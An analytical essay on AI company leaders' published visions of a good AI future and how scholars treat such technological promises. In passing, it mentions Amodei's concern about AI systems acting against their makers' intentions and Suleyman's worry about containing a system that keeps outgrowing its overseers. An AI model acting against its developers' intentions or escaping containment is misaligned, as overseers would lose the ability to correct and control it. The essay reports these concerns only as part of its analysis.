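# AI Companies' Visions of a Good Future, as Politics and as Plans

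## What is a company vision of a good AI future?

Since 2021, the heads of the largest AI companies have published essays about the good world their technology could bring. The best known are by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published one in 2025. A *vision essay* is a public text in which an AI company or its leader describes a desirable future that AI brings about. Some of these essays are widely read. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the readership of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* at nearly 600,000.

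A passage in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* shows why the genre is hard to classify. He considers how poor countries might fare in the five to ten years after the arrival of *powerful AI*, his term for AI that outperforms top experts in most fields and can work autonomously in millions of copies. He arrives at 20% annual economic growth across the developing world and calls this "a dream scenario—perhaps a goal to aim for". Half of the growth would come from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's present income per head in five to ten years.

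The arithmetic just about works. An economy growing 20% a year is 2.5 times as large after five years and 6.2 times as large after ten. If population stays constant, Amodei's starting figure of $2,000 per person becomes about $5,000 after five years or about $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. If powerful AI arrives and growth turns out to be 6%, that would not contradict Amodei, because he never wrote that 20% would happen. He wrote that it is "not what happens by default", and that "all of us" must work to make it more likely.

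### Forecasts, scenarios, plans, proposals and advertisements

A *forecast* is a statement of what is likely to happen, so events can refute it. In June 2025, Altman forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights.

A *normative scenario* describes a future that its author wants, whether or not it is likely. Events cannot refute it, but critics can give a good reason not to want that future or show that its parts do not fit together. The title of TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* is a pure example, taken from a line in a 2026 note by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

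Plans are more demanding because they name steps and who will take them. A plan fails if nobody takes the steps, or if the steps don't produce the intended result. Amodei has a plan for geopolitics, which he calls an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

A *policy proposal* is a request for a government to adopt a particular rule, tax or programme. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing companies and land because he expected them to hold most of the value in an economy where software does much of the work.

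An *advertisement* tries to make people want a product or trust a company. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains that the company bought time during the Super Bowl for its first television commercial to mark the start of what Altman, in an essay, had named the Intelligence Age. The commercial depicts sixteen things, starting with fire and the wheel and ending with ChatGPT.

Real essays mix these kinds freely, so it is hard to treat one as only a forecast or only a dream. *Machines of Loving Grace* contains what Amodei calls "my basic prediction", that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. It also contains the dream scenario for growth and the entente strategy. Amodei even discusses the risk of sounding like an advertisement. He writes that AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists", and that too much "talking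 your book" (praising what one has a stake in) is bad for the soul. His forecasts are conditional. He assumes that powerful AI comes reasonably soon, and he describes the world that follows "if everything goes right". Near the end he admits that he does not know whether this world is realistic.

*The Gentle Singularity* contains a similar mixture in about 1,700 words. It makes forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and proposes a two-step "best path forward", which is to make AI safe and then make it cheap and widely available. It also describes OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company", the sort of message that appeals to recruits and investors. Altman moves from "I hope" to "I have no doubt" in a single sentence about the jobs of the far future.

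Zuckerberg's vision is even harder to separate from his company's products. *The Future is for Everyone* begins with a philosophy of individual empowerment, then lists what "everyone will have", including a personal AI agent that works around the clock and a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. Zuckerberg introduces the list as things that Meta is building, and it is detailed enough to include the auction that would set the price of extra computing power. His forecast that everyone will have an agent is therefore also a product announcement. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes this future as "primarily good for Meta".

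The essays can still be honest, since a company can sell a product with a true forecast and a plan can start as a wish. The practical problem is that an author challenged on one kind of statement can retreat to another.

### The terms

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is unusually specific. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and work unsupervised on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026.

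He avoids the more common term *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, because he finds it imprecise. Altman uses it, but concedes in *Three Observations* that it is "a weakly defined term". He means, roughly, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Altman builds *The Gentle Singularity* around the word but gives no test for when superintelligence has arrived.

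*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Altman goes further and wants a robust guarantee that the systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". Working out what people collectively want is at least as much a job for politics as for engineering.

Two further terms come from outside the companies. *Backcasting* means starting from a wanted future and working out the steps needed to reach it. A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a widely shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable society that people expect to reach through science and technology. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed this second idea for nation states, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies it to essays by Altman and Amodei. Barkett cautions that a close reading can show that the essays are meant to become everybody's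 picture of the future, but only evidence about readers could show that they have succeeded.

### The main texts

- March 2021: *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman, OpenAI. Karpf, a critic of the industry's ideology, calls it "a manifesto of sorts".
- September 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, Altman, OpenAI, about 1,000 words. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, picked out the line that made the news.
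- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, Anthropic, between 14,000 and 15,000 words.
- February 2025: *Three Observations*, Altman, OpenAI. Willison (2025) quoted its claim that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- June 2025: *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman, OpenAI, about 1,700 words.
- July 2025: a first manifesto on superintelligence, Zuckerberg, Meta. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, noted its caution about releasing models openly.
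- January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, gives the length in his title.
- April 2026: *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI, 13 pages.
- June 2026: an essay on policy, Amodei, Anthropic, with a legislative proposal attached.
- August 2026: *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg, Meta, 6,500 words by the count of Chan and Ortutay (2026).
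- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, Anthropic.
- November 2026: a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman for limits on superintelligence.

Some of the later texts are not strictly vision essays, but they belong on this list because they give some account of how to reach a good future safely, which the earlier ones mostly lack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes his 2024 essay as "the dream" and the new one, which is about risks, as an attempt to begin "a battle plan". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote it to jar people and provoke a public debate. The two latest texts are about the speed of AI development. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, discusses Amodei's call for AI companies to slow their most advanced research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much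 smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Within about two years, Amodei and Altman had both moved from describing a good future to arguing about how fast to develop AI.

### Why it matters who writes

Many people have described wonderful futures with AI. Barkett argues that such a claim carries weight when it comes from the head of the company building the system, and would carry none of that weight coming from an anonymous blogger. Few people outside a handful of companies can see what the newest systems do, so the leaders who write these visions are among the best-informed witnesses, but they are far from neutral. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to "prophets" who present their creation as inevitable and themselves as the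 only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

Company visions also help raise money. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler found the timing of *The Intelligence Age* the most interesting thing about it, and one of his guesses at the reason was OpenAI's funding round of more than $6 billion. Another Altman post openly connected the vision to investment. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, it called for AI as universal as electricity and for massive investment in the infrastructure to deliver it.

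Anthropic is now selling shares to the public, and its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that American law requires before such a sale, names the essayist, Amodei, as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company listed Amodei's reputation among the risks it disclosed to investors, alongside catastrophe for humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money raised so far at $141 billion and thinks that the company wants to claim a "Big Mission" while sounding as normal as possible. One reason to read the filing alongside the essay is that investors can sue over a false statement in a registration document, whereas an essay on a personal website does not expose its author to the same legal risk.

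AI companies also lobby. Amodei released his June 2026 essay with a legislative proposal on testing advanced models and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs, and wrote that Anthropic would back both with substantial money. When OpenAI published its industrial policy paper, Fortune reported that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

A reader should discount the essays somewhat for self-interest, but it would be a mistake to dismiss them. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* rejects the view that Amodei's essay is just a sales pitch, and points to his argument that people need hope as well as fear. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. That seems about right, because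 a writer's stake in a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't show whether it is true.

An author's interests don't always favor optimism, either. A chief executive who asks for slower research appears to be arguing against his own interests, though a slowdown that binds every competitor would hurt Anthropic much less than one that binds only Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but the rest of its proposal for pacing depends on the whole industry joining in.

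These visions raise two questions. The first is what political effects they have on laws, investment, what the public expects, and who the public thinks should be in charge. The second is whether they can serve as planning targets, so that someone who does not trust the author could work backwards from the promised world and check whether anyone is getting closer to it. The answers may differ, since an essay can influence a legislature and still be useless to a planner. Amodei's 20% growth figure shows the difficulty. Statisticians already measure growth, and the figure gives them a number to compare it with. But the period for reaching 20% starts only when powerful AI arrives, the essay names nobody to declare that it has arrived, and nobody faces consequences if growth stays at 6%.

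## What do the companies' essays promise?

The 20% growth figure is one of several dozen guesses in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Amodei is less confident in it than in most of the others. He is most confident about biology. The essay's most dramatic promises all depend on a single estimate of how much faster scientists would make discoveries if there were many more brilliant people among them.

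### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei rejects two predictions about how much his "country of geniuses" could get done once powerful AI exists. The first is that the world would change within days, as each AI system built a better one. He replies that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and that hardware and experiments take time. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that extra intelligence would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve faster.

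To find the middle ground he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei wants to know what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
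- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Nuclear power is his example of a technology that works but that fear and regulation have held back.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Some of these limits loosen with time. For example, a clever enough biologist might invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. Amodei also expects powerful AI to help build better AI, but he predicts in a footnote that this will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits remain.

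When he discusses the human constraints, he makes the essay's largest assumption, that the AI is aligned, and he keeps it from there on. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that if the AI is unaligned "we're back to talking about risks".

He then applies the framework to biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of the progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and he gives three reasons from the field's history. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries came later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another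 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many successful projects were also small and short of money. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others. He worries less than most people about clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

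The history shows that ingenuity was scarce, but it is weaker evidence that every step after a discovery can also go ten times faster. With ten times as many promising treatments, hospitals would need far more trial patients, laboratories and doctors, and a shortage of any of these could limit progress. Amodei answers that very effective drugs need smaller trials. That helps, but it assumes that most of the new drugs will be very effective.

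He infers from the compressed century that AI-assisted medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent most genetic disease and Alzheimer's, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. For cancer, he suggests that cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, even a full century of progress, the most optimistic version of the compressed century, would cut death rates by only 87%. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

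Amodei also bases his lifespan guess on a trend, the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 years in the 20th century. He concedes that most of that gain came from saving children, whereas the next doubling would require slowing ageing itself.

He applies the same multiplier to neuroscience and thinks most mental illness "can probably be cured" through better drugs, finer tools for measuring and adjusting brain circuits, lessons from AI about how networks learn, and AI coaching. He also hopes ordinary people will have more moments of joy, creativity and calm.

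He is progressively less confident about the remaining three areas. On economic development, he thinks perhaps half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he proposes the goal of making poor countries healthier by then than rich ones are today. On peace and governance, he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". Better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats, so people would have to fight for the good outcome, and his entente strategy is a guess at how they could achieve it. If that strategy worked, AI might also make courts more impartial and help citizens get the public services they are entitled to.

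The last area is work and meaning. Amodei expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships and in difficult projects that nobody pays them for. He finds the question of income harder. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and keeps people employed. Eventually, he thinks, AI will become so capable and cheap that this is no longer true and the present economic system stops making sense. He leaves open what would replace it, saying that nobody has yet described a replacement well, but suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

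### The risks arrive fifteen months later

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers what could go wrong on the way to this future. He now describes the first essay as a picture of a civilisation that had reached adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed", and calls the passage to adulthood "both turbulent and inevitable". The dangers include AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, people who use AI for mass destruction or to seize power, and severe economic disruption.

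Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word, so the benefits and the dangers begin with the same event. The second essay therefore lists the risks a society must deal with to get the cures described in the first. His rules for discussing the subject are to avoid quasi-religious talk of doom, to admit uncertainty, and to keep government intervention as narrow as possible until there is stronger evidence of danger. He sees a "decent chance" that much more drastic action will eventually be necessary.

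In October 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, he wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which moves the earliest date to 2027, and he cited the first essay in support. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037.

### Altman's abundance

Altman's essays are much shorter and contain less argument. *The Intelligence Age*, which Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reprints in full, explains the prosperity it predicts in three words: "deep learning worked". Deep learning is the method behind modern AI, in which large networks learn patterns from data. Altman claims that it improves predictably as companies add computing power and data, and that it will therefore keep improving. He writes, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems."

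Altman expects everyone eventually to have a personal team of virtual experts, and every child to have virtual tutors. He says people's lives can become better than anyone's life is now. He predicts that triumphs such as repairing the climate, founding a space colony and gaining a complete knowledge of physics will eventually become commonplace. Superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", he writes, though it may take longer. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and five thousand is mid-2038.

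Altman describes only one risk in any detail, a shortage of computing power. Without enough chips and energy, he writes, AI would become a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is to build more infrastructure, which OpenAI also needs for its business. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) traces this sort of vision to science fiction about "superabundant" civilisations, particularly Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which technology has freed people from material want. Amodei warns in his own essay against sounding like science fiction, but he ends it with a Banks novel and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his rule.

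Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 by saying that the change had begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The singularity is an old name for the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Altman's version is gentle because people get used to each wonder as it arrives. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes.

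Altman relies on feedback loops to get there. AI helps researchers build better AI, and he imagines them doing ten years of research in one year, or even in a month. Profits from AI pay for more data centres. Robots build more robots, which build more chip factories, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. Amodei expects the physical world to limit the effect of these loops, which makes a large difference to the timetable. Ten years of research in a month would be 120 times the normal speed, compared with Amodei's figure of ten times for biology.

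Alignment is the first of the two steps on Altman's path. His example of failed alignment is social media feeds, which excel at keeping people scrolling by exploiting their short-term impulses against their long-term preferences. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would then have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets.

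The order is sensible, because giving everyone a superintelligence that nobody can direct would be reckless. But Altman offers no way to tell when the first step is complete. He also says that the world should start discussing what collective alignment means as soon as possible. If that discussion has not started, engineers working on the first step do not know what goal they are working toward.

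TechRadar compared Altman's 2026 statement of OpenAI's principles with his earlier posts and found only passing references to AGI and much more about deploying AI.

### Zuckerberg's superintelligence for each person

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025, Zuckerberg accuses others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work centrally, after which "humanity will live on a dole of its output". He proposes giving each person a superintelligence that pursues that person's own goals. It would know its owner well, and would see what they see and hear what they hear through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells. He thinks the choice between these two futures will probably be settled by the end of the decade.

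The letter says in one sentence how Meta would handle the dangers, which is by being rigorous about reducing risks and careful about which models to release openly. Zuckerberg gave a fuller answer, unlike any of the others, in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argues that no single AI could ever be good for everyone, because people want different things, and that safety comes instead from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business.

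Zuckerberg uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and not the company's. He reasons that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Altman's example of the social media feed is a good objection, because billions of people use feeds every day, including Meta's, and on Altman's account the feeds still work against what their users want in the long run. A product can be popular because it is useful or because it is hard to put down, and its popularity alone doesn't show which.

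Zuckerberg also worries about an AI that improves itself, and suggests that it might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each unit of electricity. His remedy is for companies to commit the "significant majority" of computing capacity to people's individual goals. By his own figure, that may not be enough, because a system with 2% of the world's computing power and a hundredfold advantage in efficiency would have about twice the effective capacity of everyone else combined. The balance would hold only if other people's agents got the same improvements quickly.

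His economic forecast is the most optimistic of the group. He predicts that personal AI will lead to "more employment over time rather than less", as small teams start businesses that were once too expensive to try. Meta would offer free versions of its tools to billions of people. He also gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and says that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone.

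### Suleyman's limits and Hassabis's golden age

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, starts with the problem in Altman's step one. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how people would contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. People would have to do this "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", he writes, and every company, government and laboratory would have to take part.

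His solution is *humanist superintelligence*, his term for very capable AI that stays subordinate to people, concentrates on particular problems and has limited autonomy. Microsoft would give up some capability in return for control. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

Suleyman describes three benefits: a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical care everywhere, and plentiful clean energy. The medical example fits his argument best, because a system that diagnoses disease need not also run a company or write its own successor, so it would plausibly be easier to control. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and he says human doctors solve about 20% at most. The companion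 fits less well, because it is supposed to help a person learn, act, get things done and feel supported, which covers most of life. It is hard to see how Microsoft could keep it narrow and still make it as useful as he promises.

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who leads Google DeepMind, published his fullest statement, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026. He compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and expects its effect to be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that means ten times as much change in roughly a decade. He writes that AGI would speed up the search for drugs, clean energy and new materials, until resources might no longer limit human progress. In an interview five months earlier, he called this "radical abundance", and Lichtenberg (2026) reports that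 he expected a turbulent decade before it.

He writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expects it around 2030, with 2029 possible.

The essay describes the good future in only a few sentences. Most of the rest proposes an American standards body to test the most advanced models before release, at first with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) drew attention to the body's most striking power, coordinating a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grow. Hassabis is confident that people can solve the technical problems given enough time, but thinks the present race does not allow enough. He leaves open how people would share the wealth of a "post-scarcity world" and says technologists should not answer that question alone.

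### The visions side by side

| Author | End state | Dates | Mechanism | Who decides | How people share the gains | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Most disease gone, poor countries catching up, stronger democracies | Powerful AI possible from 2026; results 5–10 years later | Millions of AI researchers make discoveries ten times as fast | A coalition of democracies sets the terms | Health campaigns, markets and state programmes; no settled answer on income | AI is aligned and society has dealt with the risks |
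| Altman, 2024 | Massive prosperity, a repaired climate, space colonies | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days", perhaps later | Deep learning improves with scale | No answer | Cheap, plentiful computing power | Enough chips and energy |
| Altman, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | Milestones for 2026 and 2027; abundance in the 2030s | AI speeds up AI research; robots build robots | Users, within bounds that society sets | Cheap superintelligence for all | Alignment comes first; governance is good |
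| Zuckerberg, 2025–26 | A superintelligent agent for every person | "The next few years" | People use their agents to invent things | Each user; Meta's board on release criteria | Free versions, with an auction for extra computing power | No single AI outweighs the rest |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI companions, expert medicine, clean energy | Medicine in "the next few years"; energy before 2040 | Specialised systems with limited autonomy | Humans stay in charge; he leaves open which ones | Cheap companions, good medicine everywhere | Containment works and rivals cooperate |
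| Hassabis, 2026 | A golden age of science, perhaps without scarcity | AGI in "a few short years" | AGI as a tool for science | A US standards body, then international rules; wider society on values | Open question | Enough time to make AGI safe |

The essays are most alike on science and medicine and least alike on control. Altman wants AI to follow what people collectively want, which Zuckerberg considers impossible. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes working alone for weeks, and Suleyman would restrict that autonomy. On sharing the benefits, the essays mostly promise access to AI, which is easier to promise than income. A free AI tutor is useful, but it does not replace the wages of someone who has lost their job.

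### Which claims could turn out wrong?

Events can refute a claim about the future only if it includes a result that people can recognise and a date by which that result should happen. Few of these claims have both.

Suleyman makes the clearest long-range forecast: "I predict we will have cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040". He doesn't define "cheap" or "abundant", but if electricity is still expensive and batteries scarce in 2040, he will have been wrong. His medical forecast is nearly as clear. Its deadline, "the next few years", is loose, but he predicts expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis and skilled planning in working hospitals, which doctors could test.

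Altman's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 have dates but are hard to test. Systems that "can figure out novel insights" could produce anything from a minor lemma to a new theory of physics. He wrote that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027, so their absence would not prove him wrong. His estimate of "a few thousand days" has no fixed end, and he also allows for delay.

Amodei's results are the most specific in the genre, including a 95% cut in cancer, half of the new health benefits reaching the poorest countries, and a tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries. Cancer registries already collect the data needed to check the first of these. As with his growth figure, the difficulty is deciding when the five to ten years begin. The doubled lifespan is even harder to check. Amodei admits in a footnote that researchers may not know within that period whether they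 have achieved it, because they would have to wait for people to grow very old.

Hassabis expects AGI around 2030 and defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". That is a demanding standard, and somebody would have to list those capabilities before anyone could apply it. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution gives two numbers without a unit.

Zuckerberg expects more employment over time, while Amodei expects that in the long run most people may have nothing to contribute that an AI could not do more cheaply. It is unlikely that both are right, though neither says when the long run begins.

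The most checkable promise in Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay is that by 2030 Meta will restore more water than it uses in the areas that supply its data centres. This promise is unrelated to superintelligence. Because it gives a quantity, a place and a year, a hydrologist with access to the meters could check whether Meta kept it.

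## What happened to earlier visions of new technologies?

It is too early to judge most of what the AI companies have promised. But people also promised that nuclear power, motorways and high-definition television would improve society, and scholars have had decades to study what became of those promises. Most of these scholars work in science and technology studies, the study of how science and society shape each other. They rely heavily on two ideas: the *sociotechnical imaginary*, or what a whole society comes to want from a technology, and the *sociology of expectations*, which concerns how a particular promise attracts money and support.

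### Nuclear power in two countries

In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) drew the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary from a comparison of how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. South Korea bought several of its early reactors from the American company Westinghouse, so the technology itself explains few of the differences between the two countries.

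Americans first knew atomic energy as a bomb. President Eisenhower offered them a vision of peaceful nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The bomb remained, though, and Jasanoff and Kim argue that the American state presented itself above all as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and had to be contained. Containment also included insurance requirements. By the early 2000s, each American nuclear site had to carry $300 million of its own cover, and the total cover for an accident was about $10 billion.

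The South Korean state wanted "atoms for development". President Park Chung Hee treated science as a way to make a poor country rich, and his authoritarian constitution of 1972 included an article promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy. In 1975, a South Korean nuclear operator could owe at most $6.2 million after an accident. By 2001 the government had raised the limit to 50 billion won, roughly $40 million, which was still less than half a percent of the American total.

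Jasanoff and Kim conclude that these two pictures led to very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. When an international project set out to supply South Korean-designed reactors to North Korea, most South Koreans welcomed it, including many activists who opposed nuclear power or sympathised with those who did. They expected it to ease tension and relieve hardship in the North. But not everyone accepted the South Korean vision. A ministry set up a foundation in 1992 to calm public fears about nuclear facilities, and the government later promised $300 million, plus $8.5 million a year, to whichever region would take its nuclear waste.

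In a 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff extended the idea of an imaginary beyond nations to companies, social movements and professions. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) recounts that she redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that also support further advances in science and technology.

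"Collectively held" means the vision has spread well beyond its author. Not everybody has to agree with it, and Jasanoff allows for several competing imaginaries in one society.

"Institutionally stabilised" means that laws, budgets and agencies keep the vision going after the people who started it have left. South Korea, for example, kept building reactors after Park died in 1979.

"Publicly performed" means that people act the vision out where others can see them. Speeches are the usual example. *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), a review by Matthew Paskins for the British Society for Literature and Science, mentions a more unusual one from the opening of a computer centre in Rwanda, where President Paul Kagame had made information technology central to rebuilding after the genocide. Schoolchildren sang a song and put on a comic sketch, which they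 had written themselves, about how computers would transform their lives.

A chief executive's essay easily meets the third condition, but it can't show that its vision meets the other two.

### How a promise becomes hard to drop

Imaginaries are fairly settled, so the concept doesn't help much to explain how a bold claim becomes a funded project. Researchers use the sociology of expectations for that. In 2006, Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", or roughly, what people say now about what a technology will be able to do later.

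The process starts with a promise about a technology that does not exist yet. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this stage, because nobody can show that the technology is useful but somebody has to keep paying for it.

The promise then attracts allies, such as investors, engineers and ministers. Scholars call a statement about the future *performative* when it helps to bring that future about. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) explains how a future can seem to change the present. People describe that future, and others respond by doing things today, such as investing, that bring it closer.

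Next, the promise becomes a requirement, which is the central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a doctoral thesis that helped to found the field. Moore's law is probably the most familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a timetable, since each assumed its rivals would meet it. Van Lente's own examples include the worldwide race for high-definition television. In such a race, a company that doubts the promise may still have to spend money on it in case its competitors are right.

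Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how investment in a promised technology gathers momentum and becomes difficult to reverse. A company that has built the factory and hired the staff has strong reasons to go on. Governments can get stuck in the same way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites an earlier study of national AI strategies that found a "lock-in" effect, in which governments needed returns on their investments and were under pressure to fulfil their promises.

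The same process can also wreck a project. Joly and Le Renard note that a technological promise may take decades to fulfil, and that its supporters are tempted to oversell it because they have to convince several audiences in the meantime. When results come later than people expected, enthusiasm gives way to disappointment. *About the network*, the web page of the Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that rely heavily on visionary claims. It warns that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results.

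So "performative" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A promise to cure a disease can raise money for laboratories and build careers without producing a cure. The money shows that people believed the promise, or at least thought others would.

Expectations and imaginaries often occur together. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Industry 4.0", a German campaign for digitally connected factories. Trade associations explained to their members what they needed Industry 4.0 for and helped them justify buying particular equipment. These expectations served immediate goals. The campaign also presented a broader picture of Germany's industrial future and its place in the world, which is closer to an imaginary.

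### From one group's vision to a shared one

Stephen Hilgartner coined the term *vanguard vision* in 2015 for a picture of the future that a small group close to a technology promotes before most people share it. His example was synthetic biology, a field that emerged around 2000 and aimed at making living things easier to engineer. The Altman and Amodei essays fit this description.

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, guidance from the Harvard STS Program, which Jasanoff founded, sets two conditions for such a vision to become an imaginary. The vision has to "take hold in other minds", and people have to start working to make it real. Jasanoff describes the process in four phases. A vision starts with an individual or a small elite, and then becomes embedded in laws, objects and habits. It usually meets resistance, and if it survives, it spreads to new places.

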